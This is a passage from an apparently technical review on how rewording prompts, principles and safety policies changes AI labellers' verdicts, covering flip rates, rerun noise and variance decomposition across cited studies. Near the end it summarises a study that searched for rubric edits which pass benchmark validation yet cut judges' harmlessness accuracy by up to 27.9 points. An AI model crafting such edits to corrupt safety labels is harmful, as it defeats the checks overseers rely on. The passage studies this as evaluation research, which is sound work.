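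Ties can also distort comparisons between statistics. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues report 84.9% agreement with human labels but a kappa of only 0.51. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Their agreement figure leaves out items that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much of the difference between 0.70 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues instead attribute gaps like this to balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it.

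Ties also raise the maximum value of some statistics. With two labels, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict can't exceed 50%. One item in *The Coin Flip Judge?* reached 56%, which the paper describes as worse than an even split. This was possible only because the judge could also choose a tie, and the most common verdict came up in 22 of 50 runs.

A study can count an unreadable answer as a disagreement, as *JudgeSense* does, or exclude it. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude refusals, arguing that a labeller that refuses has not made a judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of their calls about medical passages, so its flip rate between wordings on that task could be anywhere from 25% to 51%, depending on what the missing answers would have been. Treating refusal as an ordinary label would be worse, since a labeller that refused everything would appear perfectly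 stable. A rewording can also cause a refusal, so Bellibatlu and colleagues separately count the items that a labeller refuses under only one of the two wordings.

Researchers who drop unreadable answers assume that those answers resemble the rest. Weng and colleagues lost 55 of 300 items for Gemini 3 Flash this way. If the lost items were harder than average, the flip rate among the remaining 245 is too low. It is better to prevent unreadable answers. In Ayyagari's early tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were unreadable, mostly because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Forcing answers into a fixed format nearly eliminated the failures.

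Response order can hide a wording effect or create a false one. A labeller that always picks the first response has a flip rate of zero if both wordings use the same order, which may be what happened in the withdrawn version of *JudgeSense*. If the study shuffles the order separately for each wording, the same labeller will pick a different response on about half the items, and this may be mistaken for an effect of wording. A study can avoid both problems by running both orders under each wording and comparing labels only within the same order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* shuffled the order from run to run, so its 13.6% includes any effect of order as well as randomness.

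The position flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when the responses swap places. It belongs next to the wording flip rate because a labeller can repeat its verdicts and still be badly biased by position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same answers on reruns, yet the share of verdicts for the first response was 19 percentage points from an even split.

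Labels have more ways to flip when there are more answer options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed their five-point coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), rewording reduced agreement by an average of 7.4 percentage points more than rerunning did, down from 18.1. A different cut-off would have given a different reduction. Kappa adjusts for the number of options, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40 with two equally common labels and 0.63 with five. It can't remove the effect entirely, because neighbouring ratings are easier to confuse than opposite verdicts.

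### What probabilities add

Suppose the reordered principle lowers the probability of the frank response by ten percentage points on every item. Only items that started between 50% and 60% will flip. If these make up 8% of the data, the flip rate is 8%, although the rewording affected every item. A developer who trains on soft labels, as Bai and colleagues did, would get a different training signal on all the items.

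Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording had its smallest average effect on a task where labellers chose between two passages. They suggest that the labellers may be stable on that task, or that two answer options may be too few to show changes in their confidence.

With p(i, v) for the probability of the frank response, two averages capture what the flip rate misses:

mean shift = (1/N) Σ [ p(i, w) − p(i, v) ]

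mean absolute shift = (1/N) Σ | p(i, w) − p(i, v) |

For a labeller that reasons in writing, the share of repeated runs that pick each response is a better estimate than its final probabilities, which are usually close to 0 or 1. In the table, the three runs per cell give a mean shift of −10 percentage points from the original to the reordered version and a mean absolute shift of about 17 points. Labels moved in both directions, but on balance towards caution. Three runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, and randomness alone produces some absolute shift even if the wording has no effect.

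### What a study should report together

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of labellers and raw agreement, because the chance-corrected figures are hard to interpret when labels are skewed. A study of wording needs a few more things:

- the number of items, wordings and runs, and the flip rate for each pair of wordings as well as the average;
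- a table of counts for each pair of wordings, showing how often each label under one went with each label under the other, from which readers can calculate kappa or any alternative;
- kappa or alpha, weighted for ratings, with a statement of what the labels stand for;
- the rates of ties, refusals and unreadable answers under each wording, and how the flip rate treats them;
- the position flip rate, and whether the wordings were compared in the same response order;
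- the mean shift and mean absolute shift in probability, where probabilities or repeated runs are available;
- the disagreement between identical reruns, calculated with the same formula as the flip rate.

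## How is the effect of wording separated from resampling and from the choice of labeller?

Researchers separate these effects in two ways. They can rerun identical prompts to see how often the labels change, then subtract that rate from the flip rate across wordings, which gives the wording effect for one labeller. Or they can run every item under several wordings and several labellers, and estimate how much of the variation in the labels comes from each. The second method takes more calls, but it also measures the effect of the choice of labeller and lets researchers predict how much more reliable an averaged label would be with more wordings or labellers.

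### Subtracting repeat disagreement

Suppose a labeller judges the heartburn pair many times, picking the frank response with probability p under the original principle and q under the reordered version. The wording effect is the difference between p and q, but each single label is also partly random. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* splits test scores in the same way, into a model's long-run average on a question and the random component of one attempt.

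If the runs are independent, one label from each wording will differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the reordered version with probability 2q(1 − q). The mean of these two repeat disagreements is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it leaves

(p + q − 2pq) − (p + q − p² − q²) = (p − q)²

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the labels differ across wordings 42% of the time. Reruns differ 18% of the time under the original wording and 48% under the reordered version, or 33% on average. The remaining 9 percentage points equal (0.9 − 0.6)².

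This excess flip rate is zero whenever the wording leaves the probability unchanged, however noisy the labeller is. Over many items, it is the average of the squared shifts in probability, so small shifts contribute little. A shift of 10 percentage points on every pair produces an excess of only one percentage point. An excess flip rate of 4% could mean that 4% of the labels reverse completely, or that the probability shifts by 20 percentage points on every pair.

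In the ten-item table from the previous section, comparing every run of the original with every run of the reordered version gives a flip rate of 18.9%. Repeat disagreement is 6.7% under the original and 13.3% under the reordered version, which averages 10%, so the excess is 8.9 percentage points. Item 7, whose label reversed in every run, contributes ten points. Item 8 contributes nothing, because its single C adds as much to the average repeat disagreement as to the flip rate, and item 9 subtracts about one point.

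### What goes wrong if only one wording is rerun

It is cheaper to rerun only the original wording, but then the subtraction gives something else:

(p + q − 2pq) − 2p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

This difference can be negative even when the wording has a real effect. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, it is 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06. The rewording made the labeller more decisive, so its labels differ less often across wordings than between reruns of the original. Swapping the two wordings gives 0.42 − 0.18 = +0.24. The average of the two results is 0.09, the correct value of (p − q)².

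Bellibatlu and colleagues rerun both wordings. Their text mentions rerunning only one, but their diagram shows both, and their numbers confirm this. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with itself at a rate of 0.685 under one wording and 0.893 under the other, and they use the average, 0.789, as its baseline. They state that their measure estimates −½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)², summed over the possible answers and averaged over items. With two answers, this is −(p − q)². The sign is negative because they subtract agreement rates instead of disagreement rates.

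Weng and colleagues rerun only the original policy, three times, and count disagreements among the three pairs of runs. They prove that their estimator is unbiased, but only for the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate minus the original policy's repeat disagreement. This difference can be negative even when the wording matters. It is clearly negative in one of their results, for GPT-5.4-mini on R-Judge, a collection of agent records, where it is −2.9 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to −0.7).

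Weng and colleagues attribute this result to higher repeat disagreement on R-Judge's short, formulaic records. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the rewrites left every probability unchanged, the same noise would raise the flip rate as much as the baseline. Perhaps the rewrites made the labeller more decisive, which would itself be a wording effect. The team's use of the majority verdict of the three reruns as each record's reference may also matter. If they counted flips against that majority, the estimate would tend to fall below zero even without a wording effect, because a single run differs from a majority less often than from another single run.

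They also report −0.8 points for a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, and conclude that it has no excess sensitivity to faithful rewrites. They may be right, but a baseline from one wording can't establish this. For labellers that rarely change their answers under the original wording, the same method overstates the effect of rewriting rather than understating it. If p = 1 and q = 0.7, rerunning only the original gives an estimated effect of 30%, while rerunning both wordings gives 9%.

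Excess flip rates from the two studies are therefore on the same scale only when both wordings produce consistent answers across reruns. Rerunning the original policy more times doesn't solve this, because the baseline still leaves out the rewritten policy. When Weng and colleagues went from three reruns to six, their pooled estimates moved by at most 0.8 points. Rerunning the rewrites would have been a better use of the extra calls.

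### Why a noisy labeller can look insensitive

Noise can hide a wording effect even when both wordings are rerun. Suppose a rewording reverses a labeller's answer on 10% of pairs and changes nothing on the rest. Without noise, the excess flip rate is 10%. If random slips also reverse one answer in five, repeat disagreement rises to 32% and the flip rate to 35.6%, so the excess falls to 3.6%. In general, slips of this kind multiply the excess by 1 − 2D, where D is the repeat disagreement.

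The right figure for a developer who will train on the noisy labels is 3.6%, the share of additional labels that flip because of the wording. But this figure badly understates how strongly the labeller responds to wording when it isn't making random errors.

For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the labeller agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of labeller and task. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting lowered repeat agreement to 86.4% and hid the entire wording effect. If random errors were spread evenly across items, they would still shrink the measured effect by a fifth for a labeller with exactly 90% agreement. The real loss may be smaller, because reruns often disagree on only a minority of items. In Ayyagari's study, for example, the labels for 80% of items never changed.

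Bellibatlu and colleagues point out a problem with their own rule: repeat agreement is one of the two terms in the subtraction, so selecting on it also affects the result. With the bar, the average loss of agreement rises from 15.8 to 18.1 points on coherence ratings, falls from 3.9 to 3.4 points on relevance judgments, and rises slightly, from 4.2 to 4.5 points, on preference questions. They sensibly report the averages with and without the bar. The averages with the bar describe steadier labellers, so a developer with an unsteady one can't assume that they apply.

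They also observed the effect of noise within a single model when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and then through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature.

| Task | Set-up | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Direct | 4.4% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
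| | Harness | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Coherence | Direct | 20.8% | 0.2% | 20.6% |
| | Harness | 44.0% | 31.6% | 12.4% |
| Relevance | Direct | 7.0% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| | Harness | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.9% |
| Preference | Direct | 10.4% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| | Harness | 13.1% | 11.9% | 1.2% |

(For relevance and preference, the excess comes from only one order of the responses, so the columns don't subtract exactly.)

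More labels flipped in the harness on every task, yet the excess flip rate fell by between 40% and 86%. A reader who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the harness made the model more stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues ruled out missing answers, unreadable answers and accidental differences between the repeated prompts. They suspect that the harness amplifies the model's existing uncertainty about borderline items. Results from two newer Claude models fit this explanation. In the harness, they labelled 97% and 99% of factuality items consistently, but only 62% and 85% of coherence items. This is limited evidence about harnesses in general, but it is a good reason to test a labeller in the set-up that will produce the training labels.

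### Temperature zero and stored answers

Messing points out that setting the temperature to zero to get rid of the noise hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. At temperature zero, a model produces the most probable next word or word fragment at each step. A labeller that gives the frank response a probability of 0.51 returns the same answer as one that gives it 0.99. If the labeller reasons in writing, an early choice of words can also determine the rest of the reasoning.

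For a labeller that answers with a single letter, a study at temperature zero measures how often rewording moves the probability of an answer across 0.5. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the label, although ordinary sampling would show an excess flip rate of 9% on that pair. A drop from 0.53 to 0.47 flips the label every time, although sampling would show an excess of less than 0.5%. Such a study is useful to a developer whose training labels also come from temperature zero, but not to one who uses sampling or soft labels.

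Some noise remains even at temperature zero. In the main experiment by Weng and colleagues, repeat disagreement ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Norman and colleagues measured Krippendorff's alpha between reruns and got 0.932 for GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench and 0.840 for GLM-5 on JudgeBench. With two equally common answers, those values would correspond to repeat disagreements of about 3% and 8%.

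Numerical scores can be much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reruns accounted for 23% of the variance in one labeller's scores and 42% in another's. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, call the ratings they studied almost arbitrary in the worst case. Because this noise varies so much, each study has to measure its own baseline.

Caching can also make repeat disagreement look like zero. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent each scoring request three times, but the service that relayed the requests had cached the answers, so 99.8% of the repeated cells at first came back as byte-identical copies. Any study that compares wordings through such a service would attribute every flip to the wording, including those caused by noise. Anand caught the problem because the logs recorded an identifier for each response.

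Agreement between reruns doesn't show that wording has no effect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a small pilot in which 20 responses received identical scores on two occasions, but notes that reruns keep the phrasing fixed and so can't measure its effect. Measuring that effect requires paraphrasing the scoring instruction.

### Splitting the variance among items, wordings and labellers

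Messing uses a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much each part of the labelling process adds to the variance of the results. Suppose Y is 1 if a labeller picks the cautious response and 0 if it picks the frank one. Leaving out temperature, the model is

Y = μ + item + wording + labeller + (item × wording) + (item × labeller) + (wording × labeller) + remainder + rerun noise

Here μ is the overall share of cautious choices, and the other terms are deviations from it. The earlier formula for the variance of an average already included items, wordings and item × wording. Labellers add three more terms:

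- Labeller: one model is more cautious than another overall.
- Item × labeller: two models disagree about particular pairs, beyond any general difference in caution.
- Wording × labeller: a wording makes one model more cautious but not another.

The remainder contains more complicated combinations, such as a wording that affects one labeller on one pair. Messing treats labellers as deliberate choices rather than as a sample from a larger set. To separate all the terms, the study needs a crossed design, in which each labeller judges the same items under the same wordings.

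A wording's overall shift and its item-by-item effect change a preference model in different ways. Suppose a labeller gives the same answers on every rerun, and the reordered principle flips 10% of its labels. If half of the flips go towards caution and half away from it, the share of cautious choices stays the same, and the effect is entirely item by item. A developer who trains on many pairs then gets a noisier preference model, but not a more cautious one. If all the flips go towards caution, the share of cautious choices rises by 10 percentage points, and the preference model becomes more cautious.

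For any two wordings, these two parts add up to the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = (average shift)² + variance of the shift across items

If flips towards and away from caution balance out, the average shift is zero and the whole 10% is variance across items. If every flip goes towards caution, the average shift is 0.1. Its square, 0.01, accounts for one percentage point of the 10%, and variance across items accounts for the other nine. An overall shift can therefore be a small share of the variance even when it is large enough to change what a preference model learns.

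### What the AILuminate labels show

Messing applied the model to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The items were 141 responses by four chatbots to 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Three AI labellers judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings, with eight reruns of each combination. These labels are safety verdicts rather than preferences. Because 94% of them were "safe", nearly all the variation came from a few borderline responses.

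General differences between labellers accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. The interaction between wording and labeller accounted for 12.4%, while the overall effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Differences between items within the same hazard category made up 20.8%. The result didn't depend on one unusual labeller, since the three terms involving labellers still accounted for a combined 68% to 83% when Messing removed any single labeller.

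These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average score, so a small share for wording doesn't show that wording hardly matters. Averaging divides each variance component by the number of things the study averages over. With three labellers, the labeller variance is divided by 3, and with 141 items as well, the item × labeller variance is divided by 423 (3 × 141). Multiplying the published shares by these divisors gives the relative sizes of the components for other designs. The last two columns below use this calculation and cover only the four components listed.

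| Component | Average over 141 items, five wordings, three labellers (reported) | Average over 141 items, one wording, one labeller | A single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 43.8% | 34% | 1% |
| Item | 20.8% | 5% | 28% |
| Item × labeller | 16.7% | 13% | 68% |
| Wording × labeller | 12.4% | 48% | 2% |

The middle column describes what many developers do, and its largest component is the wording × labeller interaction. The five wordings had no common effect because they shifted the three labellers in different directions, and the shifts cancelled out. They can't cancel out this way for a developer who uses only one labeller. These estimates are rough because they rest on three labellers and five wordings, but they suggest that the choice of wording matters.

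The last column shows why we can't work out from the shares how many labels flip. The general difference between labellers dominates the average but is trivial for a single label, where disagreements about particular items matter far more. Rerun noise is also large for single labels, but it contributes less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. Messing reports only that the item × wording share is below 5%. With 141 items and five wordings, a component just under that limit could be half as large as item × labeller for a single label. The AILuminate result is therefore compatible with almost no wording flips or with quite a lot of them.

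Other studies also show that the main source of variance can differ between single scores and averages. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between test scenarios caused the most variance in single scores on MT-Bench, but differences in how severe the labellers were overall accounted for over 94% of the variance in the averaged benchmark result. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes about 17% of the variance in single essay scores to the labellers' severity, 14% to their disagreements about particular essays and 8% to reruns.

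*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also gives some support to the finding that instructions affect labellers differently. It compared prompting strategies across several languages. The overall effect of strategy explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, and the interaction between strategy and labeller explained 5.6%. Strategies differ in more than phrasing, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of faithful paraphrases.

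### Predicting the gain from more wordings or labellers

Once a study has estimated the components, it can predict how precise another design would be. With M labellers and R runs per combination, and still leaving out temperature, the earlier formula for N items and V wordings becomes

σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(labeller)/M + σ²(item × wording)/(N·V) + σ²(item × labeller)/(N·M) + σ²(wording × labeller)/(V·M) + σ²(remainder)/(N·V·M) + σ²(rerun)/(N·V·M·R)

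Reruns reduce only the last term, which is why they help an average so little.

For the AILuminate data, Messing predicted that going from one wording and one labeller to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three labellers and eight runs would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Adding labellers helps more than adding wordings on this benchmark. Based on the published shares, three labellers with one wording would cut the standard error by roughly 40%, and three wordings with one labeller would cut it by roughly 20%.

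The accuracy of these predictions depends on how well the components are estimated. With only three wordings, the calculation used earlier for five gives a 95% interval for the standard deviation of wording effects that runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also concludes that three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate. The linear model is also an approximation for yes-or-no results. When Messing refitted the MMLU data with a model designed for such results, the share of the variance due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, although items remained by far the largest source.

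The most useful design also depends on what the labels are for. If the aim is to rank chatbots, a labeller's general severity cancels out because it applies to all of them, but a labeller that favours one chatbot's style still distorts the ranking. Anand studied this with 350,000 scores and showed that adding items can't remove the distortion. With a single labeller, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

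σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × labeller))

where "system" means the chatbot in a particular configuration. For MT-Bench answers rated from 0 to 5, this ceiling was 0.80 across six current labellers and 0.60 across a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak one. When the labellers instead chose between two systems' responses, in both orders, the ceiling rose to 0.986.

This is good news for preference labels, since the choice of labeller then has little influence on which system wins overall. Labellers may still disagree on individual pairs, because those disagreements can cancel out in a ranking. We also can't conclude anything about wording from this result, because Anand kept the scoring rubric fixed. A study that used only one wording would face a similar ceiling if that wording favoured one chatbot's style.

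Averaging over wordings and labellers can't remove errors that all of them share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons under several prompting strategies, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The models resembled each other more than they resembled expert raters, and combining them worsened the match with pupils' learning. Labels with a small wording component are therefore consistent across wordings but could still be wrong.

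### How certain are the estimates?

A thousand labels provide less information if they come in related groups than if they are independent. In *JudgeSense*, each preference item appears in both response orders, and in the study by Weng and colleagues, each record appears under several rewrites. Both teams use a bootstrap that draws items at random with replacement, keeps all of each item's labels together, and recalculates the excess flip rate. The spread of the results over thousands of repetitions gives a confidence interval. Drawing labels one by one would treat related labels as independent and make the interval too narrow.

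Items can also be related to each other. The 130 preference items in *JudgeSense* come from 68 questions, and its 250 relevance items come from 50 topics. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the bootstrap by resampling whole questions and topics, and no pooled interval widened by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Similarity between related labellers has a much bigger effect on the standard errors. *JudgeSense* uses 25 labellers from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they may also share a sensitivity to particular phrasings. Anand found that labellers from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as labellers from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore treat each developer's models as one cluster when calculating standard errors for their pooled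 results. Treating all the labellers as independent would have made those errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. With clustering, the average wording effect on preference questions is no longer clearly above their threshold of 2 percentage points.

A small estimate can also mean that the study had too few items to detect an effect. At the usual 5% significance level, an effect must be about 2.8 times the estimate's standard error for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On preference questions, 13 of the 20 labellers that met the 0.90 bar had estimated wording effects smaller than this. Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly call such results uninformative rather than evidence of stability.

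The required number of items grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. When repeat runs disagree on 5% of items, the formula Weng and colleagues use gives about 185 items to detect 5 percentage points of additional disagreement, and 477 to detect 3 points. In the earlier example of a thousand heartburn-like pairs, 8% of the labels flipped under a new wording and 7% on a rerun. Detecting that one-point difference reliably would take about 5,300 pairs, and probably more, because the formula treats the rate of repeat disagreement as known exactly.

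## How much do labels change when instructions or policies are reworded?

When an AI labeller chooses between two chatbot responses, rewording the question changes about 4 or 5 more labels per hundred than rerunning it with the same wording, averaged over 20 models that range from 0 to 13. Rewording a safety policy has an effect of similar size on some labellers and no detectable effect on others. Neither result comes from rewording a principle of the kind used in Constitutional AI, and no published study seems to have tested this properly.

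### Twenty-five labellers and two wordings

The largest experiment, *JudgeSense*, tested 25 models from eight developers on 880 items from datasets that people had already labelled. Each model labelled each item twice under each of two wordings. All but one of the models ran at temperature zero. The averages below leave out any model whose repeated labels matched less than 90% of the time on the task.

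| Task | What the labeller decides | Labellers counted | Average excess flip rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1% | 11% to 25% |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 24 | 5.7% | 3% to 9% |
| Preference | Which of two chatbot responses is better | 20 | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.4% |
| Relevance | Which of two medical passages fits a query better | 24 | 3.4% | 1.0% to 5.8% |

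The intervals are based on standard errors that group models by developer. Bellibatlu and colleagues report these results as changes in agreement, so their figures are −0.181 for coherence and −0.045 for preference.

Because this measure can fall below zero only by chance, Bellibatlu and colleagues test whether each average exceeds 2 percentage points, a threshold they set after seeing the first labeller's results. Coherence and factuality pass. Preference narrowly fails, with a p-value of 0.042 where the correction for running four tests requires 0.025, and relevance fails more clearly, with a p-value of 0.11. All four tasks would pass if every model were counted as independent evidence. The best estimate of the preference effect is still more than twice the threshold, so failing the test doesn't mean the effect is small.

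Most of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale. When ratings are only high or low, the coherence effect is about 1.3 times the factuality effect instead of three times. The full effect still matters to developers who build preference pairs from scores, as Wang and colleagues do, because changing one score by one point can remove or reverse a pair.

Labellers differed widely on the preference task. Gemma 4 31B changed its verdict in one of 260 comparisons. The excess flip rate was 8.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.2% for Magistral Small and 13.1% for Llama 4 Scout. More than half of the 20 labellers were at about 3% or below, so a few sensitive models raise the average.

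Model size doesn't predict which labellers are sensitive. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters lowered Qwen3's excess flip rate on preference from 5.0% to 2.7% but raised it on relevance from 0.4% to 3.6%. Newer models are sometimes steadier. On coherence, the excess was 29.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But on preference, Llama 4 Scout was less steady than the older Llama 3.3 70B, whose excess was only 1.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about newer models, because models from different generations also differ in size and training. Their labellers are mostly small or mid-sized and include none from OpenAI, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models.

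The 4.5% average may be too low for real training data. The benchmark includes only pairs with a clear human majority, and the human votes were unanimous on 98 of the 130 pairs. Ordinary preference data contain more close calls, where a small shift in probability can flip a label. The rewordings are also slight, such as "Choose the better response" and "pick the stronger response". A principle that contains a condition, like the heartburn principle, has more parts whose meaning could change when it is reworded.

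### A much smaller test of pairwise choices

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a higher figure from far less data. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared responses to ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or 5 of the 20 model-question pairs.

A 95% interval around that 25% runs from about 9% to 49%, and it may be too narrow because it treats two labellers' verdicts on the same question as independent. Randomness probably doesn't explain all five changes. By the paper's estimate, a majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 runs about 97% of the time, so repeating one prompt should change only one or two verdicts out of 20. The response pairs were close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which makes flips more likely than in an ordinary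 dataset.

The two prompts differ in their criteria as well as in the step-by-step reasoning described earlier. One lists helpfulness, correctness and completeness, while the other mentions only which response "better satisfies the user request". This test shows that replacing a whole prompt template may change verdicts on close pairs, but not how much of the change comes from rewording.

### Rewording a written policy

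Weng and colleagues come closer to testing a principle, because they rewrote a full safety policy and had people check the rewrites. Their four main labellers were small models of the kind developers use for bulk labelling, and they added one frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol. Each labeller judged 200 to 500 records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The table gives excess flip rates, in percentage points, for the five types of rewrite. The first three are meant to keep the policy's meaning, and the next two are meant to change it slightly.

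| Labeller | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exception | Weakened force | Reversed framing | Repeat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

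The study's headline figure is 9.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with moved exceptions, but the largest effect among the faithful rewrites is 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash with changes in syntax. Weng and colleagues call moved exceptions the universal weakness, although their published example also seems to add a permission, as discussed earlier. Without moved exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash is the only labeller with an excess above 3.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2, which looks very sensitive in the headline figure, then has an excess of about one point.

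For all five labellers, replacing words with synonyms changed the labels less than changing the syntax did. This is mildly surprising, because a synonym is more likely to shift the meaning than a reordered clause. Weng and colleagues suggest that labellers respond to how a policy is laid out as well as to what it requires.

The estimate for Gemini 3 Flash depends heavily on how unreadable answers are counted. Among the records with readable reruns, 153 of the 735 comparisons with faithful rewrites had no readable verdict. Leaving them out gives an average excess of 7.6%, and counting every one as a flip gives 26.6%. The higher figure is a worst case, because the model also produced many unreadable answers under the original policy, which the rewording can't have caused.

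GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess, although the problems with noise and the baseline described earlier could hide one. With 200 records, the experiment could also easily miss an effect of one or two points. GPT-5.4-mini, a much smaller model from the same developer, also has a low excess and a high rate of repeat disagreement, so these results don't establish that stronger models are less sensitive to wording.

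The main finding held up in two further tests. On 150 records from a third collection, ATBench, faithful rewrites flipped more verdicts than reruns did for three of the four small labellers. With a second, differently structured policy, the four had average excess flip rates between 0.5% and 6.1%. But the labellers mostly flipped on different records. For any two of them, both flipped on fewer than 20% of the records where either did. This fits Messing's finding that the effect of a wording depends on the labeller, so a developer can't find the fragile items by testing a different model.

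Adding irrelevant text to a policy can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers, audit dates and similar details, between 2.5% of verdicts (Gemini 3 Flash) and 10.5% (GPT-5.4-mini) changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some verdicts change even when the same policy is rerun, so the added details may account for only about 4 points of GPT-5.4-mini's rate. Even then, they affected GPT-5.4-mini more than Gemini 3 Flash, which was the labeller most sensitive to rewriting.

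### When the policy really changes

Weng and colleagues compared their strict and lenient policies on 200 records per labeller. All the rates below include rerun noise, so the two columns are comparable.

| Labeller | Verdicts changed by a faithful rewrite | Verdicts changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 70.5% |
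| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 59.0% |

Changing the strictness flipped between 4 and 11 times as many verdicts as rewording did, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that labellers react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart.

The 32% to 71% range would probably be lower on an ordinary sample. Half of the records in the main sample are ones that people labelled differently under strict and lenient standards, but such records make up only about a tenth of the source dataset. If the 200 records have the same mix as the main sample, a labeller that matched the human labels would change about half of its verdicts. By that standard, DeepSeek-V3.2 changes too many verdicts when the strictness changes, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and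 Gemini 3 Flash change too few.

Their claim is more convincing for small changes in meaning. Weakening the policy's force or reversing its framing flipped about as many verdicts as the faithful rewrites did. This may be partly because such edits should matter only in borderline cases, and annotators thought that 30% of them hadn't changed the meaning. Even so, when a developer makes a small revision to a principle, the change in meaning may affect no more labels than the change in wording does, and comparing labels before and after would not separate the two effects.

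*Framing Matters* (2026) makes a similar comparison for prompts that ask a model to make a decision. Describing the situation in value-laden terms changed decisions more often than paraphrasing did, by an average of 21 percentage points across six model families. More vivid narration changed them no more often than paraphrasing did. The study rewords the case, not the rule for deciding it. It also treats every change under paraphrasing as noise, so it can't show how much of that noise comes from wording.

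### Rubric edits that pass validation

Developers usually test a revised rubric by checking that the labeller still agrees with human labels on a benchmark. They rarely count how many labels changed, and the benchmark check can miss large changes on other data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for rubric edits that preserved labellers' accuracy at choosing between two responses on one dataset but lowered it on another. These edits reduced accuracy on the second dataset by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 points for harmlessness.

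With two possible labels, a drop of 27.9 points means that at least 27.9% of the labels changed. This is a worst case found by looking for one, so it doesn't estimate what ordinary editing does. Two of the study's comparison methods come closer to that. Each gives 12 results, from three labellers on four pairs of datasets:

- Rewrites made without any feedback on performance changed accuracy on the second dataset by anything from a 5.0-point fall to a 3.7-point rise. Accuracy fell in nine of the 12 results.
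- Edits made only to improve accuracy on the first dataset produced changes from a 4.7-point fall to an 8.1-point rise on the second.

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an accuracy figure, so the number of changed labels could be much higher than these results suggest.

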